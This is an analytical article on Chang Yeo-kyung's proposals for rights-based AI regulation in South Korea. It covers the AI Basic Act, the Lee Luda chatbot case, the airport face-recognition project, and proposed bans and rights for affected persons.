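# Chang Yeo-kyung's proposals for rights-based AI regulation in Korea

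## Who Chang Yeo-kyung is and how the alternative law came about

Chang Yeo-kyung (장여경) is executive director of the Institute for Digital Rights, a research and advocacy organisation in Seoul. She is a leading critic of the AI Basic Act, South Korea's general law on artificial intelligence, which took effect on 22 January 2026. With allied groups, she has argued for a different law that would ban some uses of AI, give rights to people on whom companies and public bodies use AI, and require a study of whose human rights a risky system may harm. It would also stop the Ministry of Science and ICT from both promoting and supervising the AI industry. Some of these ideas are Chang's own, while others are joint demands that her institute signed as part of coalitions.

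The institute grew out of a movement that began with a surveillance scandal. In 1990 Yoon Seok-yang, a private in the Defense Security Command, exposed floppy disks on which the military kept files about civilians, and the case led to the first Korean lawsuit over personal data. In 1998 the Supreme Court recognised that citizens have rights over information about themselves. That same year, activists founded the Korean Progressive Network Center, or Jinbonet, to run network services for civic groups and to scrutinise the new technology. Chang, who tells this history in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)*, an interview from June 2026, says that single-issue campaigns could no longer keep pace with national digital policy, so Jinbonet and others helped set up the institute in 2015 for research, policy work and public teaching.

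Chang names the Lee Luda (이루다) affair as the starting point for her institute's work on AI. In December 2020 the start-up Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old woman student. It gained about 750,000 users in two weeks, and the company suspended it after roughly three. The chatbot had made abusive remarks about gay people, disabled people and Black people. Scatter Lab had built it from the KakaoTalk messages of about 600,000 people, which it took without permission from users of two other apps. It had also collected data on about 200,000 children under 14 without their guardians' consent. The privacy regulator fined the company in April 2021, and in August 2025 a court awarded damages to people whose data it had used. These details come from an interview with Chang, *‘영향받는 자’의 권리* ("The rights of the affected person") (Kim, 2026).

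In February 2021 the institute and four other groups took the case to the Human Rights Commission, an independent state body that can only make recommendations. They asked for compensation for the victims, an effective system of impact assessments and audits, an equality law, and a right to refuse profiling and automated decisions, according to Lee's *Preventing the Abuse of Artificial Intelligence Technology*. These demands already included much of the later programme. Chang says the Commission dismissed the complaint because Lee Luda was not a human being. She compares this to a consumer agency rejecting a report of a defective care robot because the robot is not human.

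Her institute kept pressing the Commission to take a position on AI and did research for the human rights guidelines the Commission issued in May 2022, as she recalls in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *South Korea Faces Discussion and Concerns Regarding an ‘AI-Based Society’*. The Commission had already asked the National Assembly in 2020, before Lee Luda became known, to put rights protections into an AI promotion bill, as Park reported in *Human Rights Commission Urges Inclusion of Human Rights Protection in AI Legislation*.

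### The AI Basic Act and its European counterpart

The AI Basic Act combines industrial promotion with fairly light duties for companies. The science minister draws up a national AI plan every three years, subject to approval by a committee under the President, and the government can support research, technical standards, the training of specialists and regional clusters of AI firms. "AI business operators" must tell users in advance that a product runs on generative or high-impact AI, and must label generated output, including deepfakes that people could take for real. Operators of models trained with very large amounts of computation must also identify and reduce risks.

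High-impact AI is the Act's category for systems in listed fields that may seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. According to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, the fields include the provision of public services and the assessment of school pupils, and the government can add more by presidential decree. Operators in these fields must take measures for safety and reliability. In *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea*, a joint report by Jinbonet and the institute, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2025) interpret the Act to mean that the science ministry can investigate an operator that neglects this duty and order a correction, but that a fine follows only if the operator disobeys the order. Just before the Act took effect, Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act*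 reported that the ministry would levy no fines for at least a year and would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations.

Korean groups measure their own law against the EU AI Act, which the European Parliament passed in March 2024. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans uses that the EU considers incompatible with its basic values, such as social scoring, with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. High-risk uses, in fields like biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and essential services, are legal but carry heavy duties. Below them, Ahn, Park and Jang of Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute describe a limited-risk level, where companies mainly owe users transparency, and a low-risk level with hardly any burden. General-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules. The European Commission has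 since proposed a "digital omnibus" of deregulation, which Chang told Kim had shocked European groups.

In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, a study of the Korean Act's limits in social security, Yang (2025) describes the Act as a mixture of the European model, which stresses basic rights, and the American model, which stresses industry, with somewhat more weight on industry. Chang's verdict is similar but harsher.

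### From the 2021 declaration to the Act

On 24 May 2021, a month after the fine over Lee Luda, 120 groups published a declaration calling for an AI law that would include a national system of supervision, transparency and participation, the assessment and control of risks, and a mechanism for redress. Oh Byoung-il, Jinbonet's president, lists these demands in an article for the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network to which Jinbonet belongs. By contrast, the government's national AI strategy of December 2019 was based on allowing first and regulating later, with an ethical code to help companies regulate themselves.

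The idea then appeared in a bill, merged from several lawmakers' proposals, that a subcommittee of the National Assembly's science committee passed on 14 February 2023. Its "permit first, regulate later" clause would have let companies bring new AI to market before the state set limits. The bill contained no duties to control risk and no remedy for people harmed by AI. Civic groups objected, the science ministry responded in April, and the groups sent a rebuttal. On 21 August 2023 the Human Rights Commission advised the Speaker to remove the clause and add safeguards against discrimination and rights violations, including human rights impact assessments. Chang and colleagues write that the Assembly completely ignored this opinion, though the ministry did later drop the clause, as the Commission had first asked. The ministry conceded little else and, according to the same account, privately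 told companies that it had "minimally incorporated civil society's opposing views". The bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024.

By then the groups had started drafting their own bill. Digital rights organisations, including Jinbonet, wrote a first draft in 2023 and presented it to a wider circle of activists and experts at a forum on 22 November. In July 2024 an alliance of 14 groups announced that it would soon submit its version, as Yoo (2024) reported in *South Korean civic groups to draft own AI bill*. Chang told Kim that the groups worked on it over the summer and were preparing to have it introduced in August, but found that 19 other bills had already been introduced. She probably conflated two moments, since her own institute still counted 11 pending bills at the end of October, and 19 is the number that the committee eventually merged.

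Chang believes lobbying explains the number of bills. Most came from members of the subcommittee that would review them and differed in only a few provisions. She says she had seen the same pattern earlier with an insurance bill, when industry had a plan B and a plan C. Eight of the 11 bills pending in October did define high-risk fields in nearly the same way, but it is her inference that lobbyists were behind the similarity.

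That comparison of the bills comes from *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024), a civil-society opinion on the AI bills dated 31 October 2024. Its authors were the institute, Jinbonet, the watchdog People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, and the digital committee of Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers. It is a joint position paper and should not be mistaken for the text of the civil-society bill, but it sets out in detail what these groups wanted from a law five weeks before they filed theirs. They asked for:

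- a definition of AI compatible with the OECD's, because the one in most bills was so broad that it also took in older software;
- bans written into the statute itself, and a longer list of high-risk fields;
- separate duties for companies that develop AI and for deployers, the organisations that use it on people in their own work, with penalties for breach;
- duties for general-purpose models, including disclosure of an outline of the training data and of how the company handles copyright and privacy;
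- rights and remedies for people affected by AI;
- an independent authority to supervise all this.

Much of the paper is about the bills' unclear terms for the parties involved. Most of the bills left it unclear whether a hospital that diagnoses patients with an AI system was a business operator or a "user", and the patient appeared nowhere. A person whom the police profile with AI can hardly count as a user of the service, and may not even know about the profiling. The groups argued that a law has to distinguish these parties before it can set out their duties to each other. The science ministry said that penalties needed social consensus first, and the groups asked whether the other provisions didn't need it too.

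The Assembly moved faster than the civil-society groups. After a public hearing in September 2024, the science committee merged the 19 bills into one in two subcommittee meetings. The groups' own draft never formally became a bill. They filed it as a legislative petition on 3 December 2024 through Kim Nam-geun, a Democratic Party lawmaker, hoping it would serve as a stepping stone for later amendments. On the same day, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December and passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December, during the worst political crisis in decades, with what Choi, in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, calls overwhelming bipartisan support. To Chang, its passage at such a moment showed lobbying power that civil society could not match. The Act may also have passed simply because both large parties wanted to help the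 AI industry. Oh wrote in a second article for APC that it went through under the banner of "cooperation for people's livelihood", and adds that the groups had never opposed an AI law as such and wanted one quickly.

Chang still counts three gains. The "permit first, regulate later" clause stayed out of the Act, though in her words only barely. The Act includes the human rights impact assessment, but calls it an "impact assessment". It also defines the affected person (영향받는 자) as someone on whom an AI system is used or whose life its output changes, whether or not they operate it. The law now recognizes people like the patient in the hospital, though Chang concedes that the definition gives them no specific protection.

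The first gain was less narrowly won than she suggests, since the government camp's 2024 bill had already left the clause out and only two of the 11 bills pending in October revived it. The second is weak, because operators need only "make efforts" to carry out an assessment. Chang and colleagues also list smaller improvements in the Act, including the OECD definition and a right to file reports and complaints. They then list what is missing, starting with the bans, and criticise an added exemption for AI for defence or national security.

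### Social policy or industrial policy

Chang's particular demands rest on a general claim, which she made to the Heinrich Böll Foundation, that "AI policy should be treated as social policy, not just industrial policy." Her example is care for the elderly. Old people who can no longer manage at home move into nursing facilities, which cost the state more, so the government's AI Action Plan proposes to put care robots into homes while building up the robotics industry. She says the planners largely left aside whether the robots would improve care, because the welfare ministry had little say. She makes the same complaint about the National AI Strategy Committee, the presidential body that steers AI policy. About 80% of its members were men, few represented citizens or workers, and the gender equality ministry and the competition authority were largely absent. She says the science ministry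 runs the committee in practice.

The government's argument starts with economic growth. The National AI Strategy Committee's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (Action Plan, 2026) describes the economy as at a critical juncture and AI as the key to new growth and a better quality of life. It aims to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Industry and government also argue that because adoption is still at an early stage, Korea should strengthen its own companies first and can introduce rules step by step. Some opponents of regulation say the EU regulates because it has fallen behind, while Korea has Naver and Kakao to protect. When the ministry published its draft enforcement decree in November 2025, people in the industry warned that regulation would "hinder AI competitiveness", as Lee (2025) reported in *S. Korea*.

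The Action Plan includes an "AI basic society" among its 12 strategic fields, and the committee says it held about 100 meetings in three months to write the draft. But Chang objects to who took part, and the number of meetings does not address that. The argument from timing looks even weaker, given the cases the four groups cited in their October 2024 paper. They say Kookmin Bank dismissed 240 call-centre staff at once in December 2023 after bringing in an AI service. They also cite an industrial robot that crushed a worker to death a month earlier after misidentifying him as a box.

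Chang admits that the public does not yet feel much of this. People experience generative AI as a convenience, she says, but do not see the systems that decide about jobs, loans or benefits. She also blames a widespread belief that technology advances rationally by itself and that regulation only hinders it.

She has responded by widening the alliance. Four groups signed the opinion of October 2024. On 29 December 2025, fifteen groups, now including trade unions and a consumer organisation, signed *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea’s recommendations*, a statement on the draft enforcement decree. In late March 2026, environmental, women's and digital rights organisations formed a coalition called the Civil Society Joint Action for Strengthening AI Accountability and Publicness, or AI Civil Action. It focuses mainly on the AI Basic Act, but soon had to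 deal with a bill for a special act on data centres too. The Assembly's science committee handled that bill without consulting the committees responsible for the environment. The bill had already cleared the committee by the time AI Civil Action heard of it, and the full Assembly passed it within days.

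## Which uses of AI would be banned or strictly controlled

The AI Basic Act contains none of the bans that Chang and colleagues wanted. It allows any use of AI within its scope, as long as the operator of a high-impact system takes the required measures. The groups think some uses are wrong whatever measures the operator takes, and they want the National Assembly to name those uses in the statute.

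They want the list fixed in advance because complaints tend to come too late. The police have reportedly finished developing and testing CCTV that identifies people, tracks them and predicts crimes. In an article for APC, Oh Byoung-il asked how anyone could guarantee that the police would not use it to watch ordinary citizens. A person who suspects this has to prove harm in court. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 2)*, a later instalment of her June 2026 interview, Chang explains how hard that is when the state or a company controls the evidence. A ban would apply before anyone had collected the data. Unlike additions to the high-impact fields, it would also not depend on a presidential decree.

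### The European list and the Korean demand

The model is Article 5 of the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices:

- harmful manipulation and deception;
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities;
- social scoring;
- assessing or predicting the risk that an individual will commit a crime;
- untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage to build face recognition databases;
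- emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions;
- sorting people by biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics;
- real-time remote biometric identification by law enforcement in publicly accessible places;
- generating sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

Some of these bans are limited in scope. *Insights from the Incheon Airport Case in South Korea* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) describes exceptions that let police use real-time identification to search for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. Chang and colleagues add that a court must approve such uses beforehand. The ban on crime prediction covers only predictions based solely on a person's characteristics, so police can still work from objective,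 verifiable facts connected with a crime.

Chang and colleagues single out two items from the European list, real-time face recognition in public places and predictive policing, because both are among the aims of the Korean police's technology plan. By 2024 the police had linked 297 types of data on one platform, 172 of them from outside the force, and they plan to use such data to train AI models. Police records can include people's political views and trade union membership. The report contrasts this with a February 2023 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which struck down laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police run automated analysis on almost unlimited data.

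Chang and colleagues also write that international human rights norms prohibit real-time face recognition by police in public. This claim is too strong, because apart from the EU Act, their evidence is a 2021 call by the UN human rights chief for a moratorium on face recognition that lacks legal controls. They also list emotion recognition among the uses that the high-impact category should cover, so in that report they want it controlled rather than banned.

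The government refused, arguing that no country outside the EU had banned particular AI systems and that bans could hold back industry. The first argument was weak. Korea celebrated being the second in the world, after the EU, to pass an AI law of this kind, so its only precedent contained bans. Korea had also banned one use of AI itself. Since January 2024, its Public Official Election Act has forbidden campaigning with AI-made deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote. It is less clear whether other countries have such bans in 2026. EPIC (2026), an American privacy organisation, endorsed a Senate bill in February that would, if passed, stop immigration officers from using face recognition.

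If a use of AI is harmful enough, Korea should not hold back from banning it just because few other countries have, and the government was glad to be early with the rest of the Act. Some Korean officials openly acknowledge the danger. *EU, Korea call for stronger human rights safeguards in AI era* (Kumar, 2026) reports that Shin Hee-sun of the foreign ministry spoke about the risks of AI-powered surveillance and automated hiring at a conference in Seoul in December 2026. The worry about industry is a more serious objection, since companies can lose business because of a ban. A project at Korea's airports helps show what is at stake on both sides.

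### The airport project

In April 2019 the Ministry of Justice and the science ministry began developing an "Artificial Intelligence Identification and Tracking System" for airport immigration checks, which until then had relied on fingerprints. Chang says it would have recognised passengers' faces and movements in real time, and identified and tracked behaviour it defined as "abnormal" or "suspicious". The ministries also wanted to help Korean companies acquire computer vision technology early, with the state as a first customer.

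To train the system, the Ministry of Justice filtered 320 million of its immigration records by photo quality and kept about 170 million, roughly two thirds of them on foreigners. The data included facial images, passport numbers, nationality, year of birth and gender. Companies trained their algorithms on this data in a laboratory that the government had set up. Chang and colleagues count 12 companies, while the Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court Dismisses Petition Over Providing Immigration Biometric Data* gives 24. The companies had no clear contracts because the government planned to pick the best performers later.

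The science ministry's agency for the IT industry valued the facial data at between 500 billion and 1 trillion won. It pointed out that companies would otherwise have to get each person's consent and spend 20,000 to 100,000 won per person collecting the data. Separately, the Ministry of Justice installed hundreds of cameras to film real travellers for the part of the system meant to detect abnormal behaviour.

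The travellers did not know about this until the press reported it in October 2021. According to the AI Incident Database, six groups, including Chang's institute, called for a halt. The ministry removed the cameras, and the project ended that December. The ministry destroyed the facial data in March 2022.

Getting the project ruled illegal proved much harder than stopping it. The Personal Information Protection Commission, Korea's privacy regulator, found it "generally legitimate". As Lee and colleagues reconstruct its reasoning, the features that software extracts from a face are sensitive information, which an agency may process only with consent or where another statute allows it. Nobody had asked the travellers for consent, but the regulator held that the Immigration Act allowed the processing, because the Act's purpose is safe border control and the AI was meant for border control.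 It treated the companies as contractors with no independent interest in the data. It punished only the ministry's failure to disclose the outsourcing properly, with a fine of 1 million won, about 700 dollars.

This reasoning is hard to accept. Chang and colleagues argue that the Immigration Act lets officers compare a traveller with that traveller's own stored data, which is a one-to-one check. Picking a face out of a crowd means comparing one person with many, and the Act does not mention it. The companies also seem to have had an interest of their own, since the science ministry's agency had promoted the project as a way for them to get data they would otherwise have had to buy. According to Chang, the companies later obtained intellectual property rights from the work and advertised its export to the United States.

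About 20 Koreans and foreigners asked the ministry whether it had used their data. It refused to tell them, saying it could not identify individuals from facial data alone, even though its project was for face recognition. They applied for mediation, but the committee dismissed the request because the data no longer existed. In 2022 four groups, again including Chang's institute, asked the state auditor to investigate. 한국법률일보, a legal newspaper, quoted them as saying that no other state had handed over real faces so that companies could develop products and win patents. The auditor closed the case for lack of grounds.

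That left the Constitutional Court, where applicants had filed two complaints between December 2021 and July 2022. On 26 February 2026 the court unanimously dismissed the case without ruling on whether the project had violated anyone's rights. It found that the applicants no longer had an interest to protect, because the training had ended and the ministry had destroyed the data. The justice minister had told the court there were no plans to resume such a project, and the judges saw no concrete risk that it would be repeated.

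Chang takes the outcome as a sign that even judges can fall for the belief in technology and growth. A more ordinary explanation is that the court declined to judge a practice that had already stopped. Lee and colleagues describe a very similar ending in Germany, where Hamburg's police had run face recognition on images from the protests at the 2017 G20 summit. The data protection authority ordered the police to delete the database. By the time the case reached the higher administrative court, the database was gone, and the court considered the dispute resolved. This explanation supports bans better than Chang's does, because it doesn't depend on what Korean judges think of technology. If deleting the evidence can end the case, a rule that applies before the project starts is much more useful than a right to complain afterwards.

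But the project also weakens the case for the ban that the groups have in mind. Public criticism stopped the project without a ban, and Article 5, copied into Korean law, would probably not have covered it. The European ban on real-time identification applies to the use of such systems, not their training, and the preamble to the EU Act excludes border control from "publicly accessible spaces". The ban on scraping covers images from the internet and CCTV, but the ministry trained the companies' systems on its own immigration files. Chang and colleagues cite the European rule against the project as if it clearly applied.

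Korea would need either a wider ban than Europe's or a stricter data protection law to stop the next such project at the start. Lee and colleagues favour a stricter law over a ban. They argue that police use of face recognition needs specific authorisation by statute. They would also limit agencies to the biometric data they need, make them disclose when and why they collected it, and set dates for deleting it.

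A ban on using the airport system would have removed the companies' first customer. It might not have removed their reason to develop the technology, since the science ministry's agency expected it to spread to banking, shopping and the search for missing children. The companies would mainly have lost free access to the faces of people who had never agreed to help them. That loss would have been real, but the state had no obligation to prevent it.

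### What the high-impact category leaves out

Besides the bans, the groups want a longer list of uses that the law permits but controls. The Act's high-impact list explicitly mentions biometric information only for criminal investigation and arrest. Travellers at an immigration desk are not suspects, so it is doubtful that the airport system would have counted as high-impact.

Chang and colleagues name several other uses that the Act may not cover:

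- biometric systems outside criminal investigation;
- emotion recognition;
- judgments and decisions by courts or executive bodies;
- other uses of state power that could infringe basic rights, such as prosecution;
- systems that influence elections and voting;
- the operation of communications networks;
- systems that affect product safety.

They call the position unclear, which is fair because the Act's general entry for public services might cover some of these uses. The EU treats remote biometric identification and emotion recognition as high-risk where it does not ban them.

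In August 2023 Korea's education ministry issued guidelines for AI digital textbooks with a dashboard that monitors pupils' work during and after class. The dashboard also has features to detect pupils' moods, and it passes this information to parents. Chang and colleagues do not know whether the textbooks use emotion recognition to do this, and they want someone to check. If the textbooks do, the practice would be illegal in an EU school. In Korea it might not even count as high-impact, although the Act includes the assessment of pupils in that category.

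The AI Basic Act also exempts defence and national security systems entirely. According to Chang and colleagues, the Assembly added this exemption at the request of the National Intelligence Service. The government and the Assembly say that separate legislation should cover these systems, but nobody knows when it will come. The groups would have preferred the Act to apply to military and intelligence systems until the Assembly passed special laws for them. They point to the intelligence service's record of political interference and to the army's part in the martial law of December 2024, three weeks before the Assembly voted on the Act.

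The EU Act offers little support for the proposals on this point, because it also excludes AI that serves exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. The argument has to rest on Korea's own history, which supports it strongly.

Workers may be the next group to gain some protection. In the summer of 2026, Jeon Jong-deok of the small Progressive Party and ten other lawmakers proposed classifying AI as high-impact if it significantly affects decisions on job placement, task allocation or personnel management. The bill also covers people who provide labour without being employees. Its sponsors argue that employers now use AI well beyond hiring, and that it can lead to excessive control and threaten job security. The EU already classifies AI used to manage workers as high-risk.

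The bill was one of nine amendments to the Act that lawmakers introduced between 22 June and 3 August, according to 안 (2026) in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Others would relax the labelling of AI-generated content or make it easier to train models on non-personal data. On 7 August, seven of the nine were with the Assembly's science committee and two were still in the public notice stage.

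### Europe as a moving reference point

All these comparisons assume that the European rules stay put, and in 2026 some of them moved. The European Commission had proposed its Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance were not ready. The EU adopted the final text on 29 June 2026, and it took effect on 27 July. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates:

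| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| The eight original bans | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as employment, education and biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

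The new ban covers apps made to "undress" people in photographs. It also bars companies from putting any other system on the market if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of its design and it lacks adequate safeguards against them. The Omnibus loosened other parts of the Act. Companies no longer have to ensure their staff understand AI, and most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery.

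In her interview shortly before the final vote, Chang said that critics already saw the EU Act as a retreat from its original ambitions, and she correctly named the staff training duty as one of the provisions under threat. But the Omnibus gives her a better precedent for bans than before, since the EU kept all eight and added a ninth. Even Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says the EU mainly gained time.

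The delay weakens the comparison for high-risk uses. Korea's duties for high-impact AI have applied since January 2026, though the ministry is holding back on fines, while Europe's stricter duties will not apply to biometrics or employment until the end of 2027. The European rules therefore cannot yet prove to Korean lawmakers that such duties are workable, because no company has had to follow them. But Chang's case does not rest on Europe alone. She told the Heinrich Böll Foundation that her institute was particularly interested in the call by civic groups in the European debate for a human rights-based approach, and in UN documents on the same theme.

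She also replies that Korea is deregulating faster than Europe and started with weaker protections. The Assembly has already passed legislation that lets developers of self-driving vehicles use personal data without consent. In June 2026 she described a plan to extend this to AI development in general, provided that the Personal Information Protection Commission, which cleared the airport project, approves each use. Under this plan, a ministry would no longer need to rely on the Immigration Act to train companies' systems on travellers' faces.

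## Rights to explanation, objection and remedy

The travellers in the airport case could not prove harm because the ministry would not tell them whether it had used their data. Chang wants the law to protect people in that position before harm occurs. She calls them affected persons, as distinct from victims, whom the law of damages exists to compensate.

A victim has to prove in court that the defendant caused the harm, and the opacity of AI models makes that harder still. As Chang explained to Kim, human rights standards dealt with this problem by making companies responsible before harm occurs. The idea grew out of efforts to hold multinational companies to account in the 1990s and 2000s, which led to international standards in 2011 and to European due diligence laws in the 2020s. A company must look for risks in advance, so it has to identify the people it might harm, known as affected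 persons. The next step is to ask what rights they have.

Chang thinks people should have a right to know when an organisation has introduced an AI system and will use it on them. They should be able to get an explanation of the result, object to it, and take part in assessing the system's impact on human rights. They should also be able to refuse, or ask the organisation to leave them out.

She admits that nobody has yet worked out how an individual could refuse a large-scale system with collective effects. If one person withdraws from a model trained on millions of records, the model hardly changes, and that person still has to live with how it treats people like them. Yang points to the more everyday problem that people who object when a company tells them about its AI may have to go without the service.

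Another approach is to make it easier for victims to prove their claims. On 30 November 2026, at a debate about a planned law to protect users of AI services, the lawyer Kim Ha-na discussed families who sue after a young person's death following conversations with a chatbot. She proposed that companies keep records of such conversations, that users have a right to see them, and that the company bear the burden of proof. *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽⋯챗봇 과몰입 막고 에이전트 통제권 보장* (서, 2026) also reports a proposal to presume that a company was negligent if its AI agent caused harm by acting without the user's confirmation. Chang's programme needs similar rules, since she wants remedies after harm as well as prevention. But the planned law is for people who use AI services, and a patient whose hospital uses AI is not a user in that sense.

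### Data, algorithms and long-term effects

Chang sorts the rights into three layers, covering data, algorithms, and the long-term effects of AI in a particular field. In one of her examples, a call centre's AI system may learn from agents' conversations with customers without anyone telling the agents. She thinks agents should have a right to know this and to keep their conversations out of the training. Korean law does not yet let them opt out, so she advises unions to bargain for that right. Some American unions have already got employers to agree not to use the content of calls to evaluate individual workers.

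Chang would like companies to ask people for separate consent before training AI on their personal data, instead of including it in a blanket consent as they do now. But she accepts that asking everyone beforehand is hardly realistic when a model needs so much data, so she is interested in letting people opt out. In the United States, illustrators who feared for their jobs demanded that AI companies remove their work from the training data. In 2024, she says, California passed a law requiring companies to disclose training data, but an opt-out failed because companies fought it.

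An opt-out is of little use to people who do not know that a company has their data, so disclosure has to come first. The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a detailed summary of their training content, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025). The four groups asked for something similar in October 2024. In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's list of the AI Basic Act's articles (2026), only one title mentions training data. That title is about government policy measures and appears in the chapter on fostering the industry. Even from a summary like the EU's, a call-centre agent probably could not find out whether a model had been trained on their calls.

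Chang thinks people who are turned down for a job or get a wrong cancer diagnosis from an algorithm should be able to find out why. She does not think companies need to publish their source code, because it may be a trade secret and most people could not understand it. She would rather have regulators or independent experts examine the system, but they can only do that if the company has kept records. When the privacy regulator asked the makers of Lee Luda how many children under 14 were in their data, they said they did not know because they had not recorded it.

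She adds that EU law requires companies above a certain size to have an independent auditor. That rule comes from the Digital Services Act and applies to very large online platforms and search engines, so it would not cover a typical maker of hospital or hiring software.

Chang says that call-centre AI dehumanises agents and makes them work harder to keep up with the machine. These effects would remain even if an employer disclosed all its data and explained every decision. She wants people who know each field to study such effects, with the labour movement looking at work and health specialists looking at medicine.

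### Where the duties stop

Chang uses the example of a hospital to show who would have to respect these rights. A global company such as Microsoft or IBM develops a general-purpose AI model. A Korean company such as the telecoms firm KT buys it and adapts it to the Korean market. A hospital buys the adapted system, which decides whether patients have surgery or in what order they are admitted. In January 2026, shortly before the Act took effect, Chang said that the science ministry's draft rules put duties on companies like Microsoft and KT but exempted the hospital because it merely used the technology. She called this the biggest problem with the Act.

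The final rules largely support her view, though the terminology obscures this. The Act regulates companies that develop and supply AI, and companies that use someone else's AI to provide a product or service. English accounts of Korean law often call the second group "deployers", but Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) warns that the Korean categories do not match the European ones. KT would fall under the Act. A hospital that only applies KT's system to its patients is a "user", and users are outside the regulation, as the law firm Shin & Kim notes. Under the ministry's final guidelines, according to Shin & Kim, someone who merely uses AI output to make their own content, for example with OpenAI's video generator Sora, also counts as a user. Lawyers who write that deployers have duties in Korea and Chang, who says they have none, can both be right because "deployer" can refer to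 either group.

However, she overstates her case when she says that Korea has exempted all of them. A hospital that offered patients its own AI symptom checker would probably count as a business operator, and other statutes still apply to a hospital that only uses AI. The boundary between operators and users is also uncertain. In *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Eichen finds the Act vague about which duties apply to whom in the supply chain, and the guidelines that clarify it are not binding.

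| Party | AI Basic Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the general-purpose model | Labelling of generated output; safety duties for the very largest systems | Technical documentation for companies that build on the model; public summary of the training data |
| Company that adapts it for a high-impact or high-risk use | Risk management, a method for explaining results, protection of users, human oversight, records | Similar but more detailed duties, including instructions for the hospital |
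| Hospital | None, as a mere user | Follow the instructions, have competent staff oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months |
| Patient | A general principle that they should receive an explanation | A right to an explanation from the hospital, but only for some uses |

Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets out the hospital's duties, and Article 86 gives the patient a right to an explanation. A person can ask the deployer what part the AI played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 also covers only the uses listed in Annex III, such as ranking emergency patients by urgency. A cancer detection tool is normally high-risk because it is a medical device, and Article 86 does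 not cover it on that ground. Chang is therefore wrong that every deployer in Europe must explain itself to the patient.

Article 27 requires an assessment of the impact on fundamental rights, but only from deployers that are public bodies, private providers of public services, or companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer does not have to carry one out. The Omnibus has also postponed Article 26 and the other duties for high-risk uses.

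Chang's hiring example supports her argument better than the hospital example does. She says that a public institution, when asked why it had rejected an applicant, could only answer that another company had supplied the software and given the applicant a B. In June she told the Heinrich Böll Foundation about a "level 2 rating" that neither the employer nor the applicant understood. Hiring is on the European list, so once the rules apply, an employer will have to tell applicants that it uses such a system and, on request, explain the main elements of a rejection. A vendor's grade alone would hardly be enough. Hiring also counts as high-impact in Korea, but an employer that only uses the software has no obligations to the applicant under the Act.

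### What Korean law already gives

In January, Chang said the Act had no specific protection for affected persons. In June, she said it recognised that they should have a right to an explanation, but did not specify how to get one. The Act states this only as a principle. According to a summary in the Vietnamese journal Pháp luật và Phát triển, Article 3 requires that affected persons receive clear and meaningful explanations of the main criteria and principles behind a result, "within technical and reasonable limits". It does not specify who has to explain, how soon, or what happens if nobody does.

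The ministry's powers to investigate do not fill this gap. They cover the articles on labelling, the safety of very large systems and high-impact AI, but not Article 3, according to the software industry group BSA (2025). None of the article titles in the official list mentions objection or remedy. Choi notes that operators of high-impact AI do need a method for explaining results. The fine for ignoring a correction order is at most 30 million won (about 20,000 dollars), according to Chambers and Partners' *Doing Business In* (2026).

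People can complain to the ministry, but under the draft decree it could decline to investigate if it judged a complaint's purpose improper, for instance because the complainant sought private gain. A patient who wanted to know why she had not been given an operation might struggle to show that her interest was not private.

A 2026 amendment gives "AI-vulnerable groups", meaning people who have difficulty using AI products, a say in policy. In May the ministry proposed to include job-seekers, farmers and women returning to work, as reported in Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). It reasoned that these people have less access to expensive AI services. But job-seekers may have a bigger problem with the AI that employers use on them.

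Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act gives people a stronger right. They can demand an explanation of a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties, and in some cases refuse the decision. Chambers and Partners cites lending and employment as examples. Korea's credit information law contains a similar right to an explanation. Article 37-2 binds hospitals and employers directly, so it partly fills the gap in the AI Basic Act.

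The word "fully" limits the article, though. If a recruiter looks at the vendor's grade and signs the rejection, a human has taken part, and the article may no longer apply. People also cannot refuse a decision that rests on their consent, a contract or a statute, and an applicant who wants the job will usually consent. The article also excludes automatic administrative decisions, reportedly because people can already challenge those under administrative law. This exclusion is narrow, since Chang and colleagues found that by late 2024 only one statute, on imported food, allowed such decisions. For online government services that use AI, agencies need only "strive" under the guidelines to guarantee that people can refuse, object and get an explanation.

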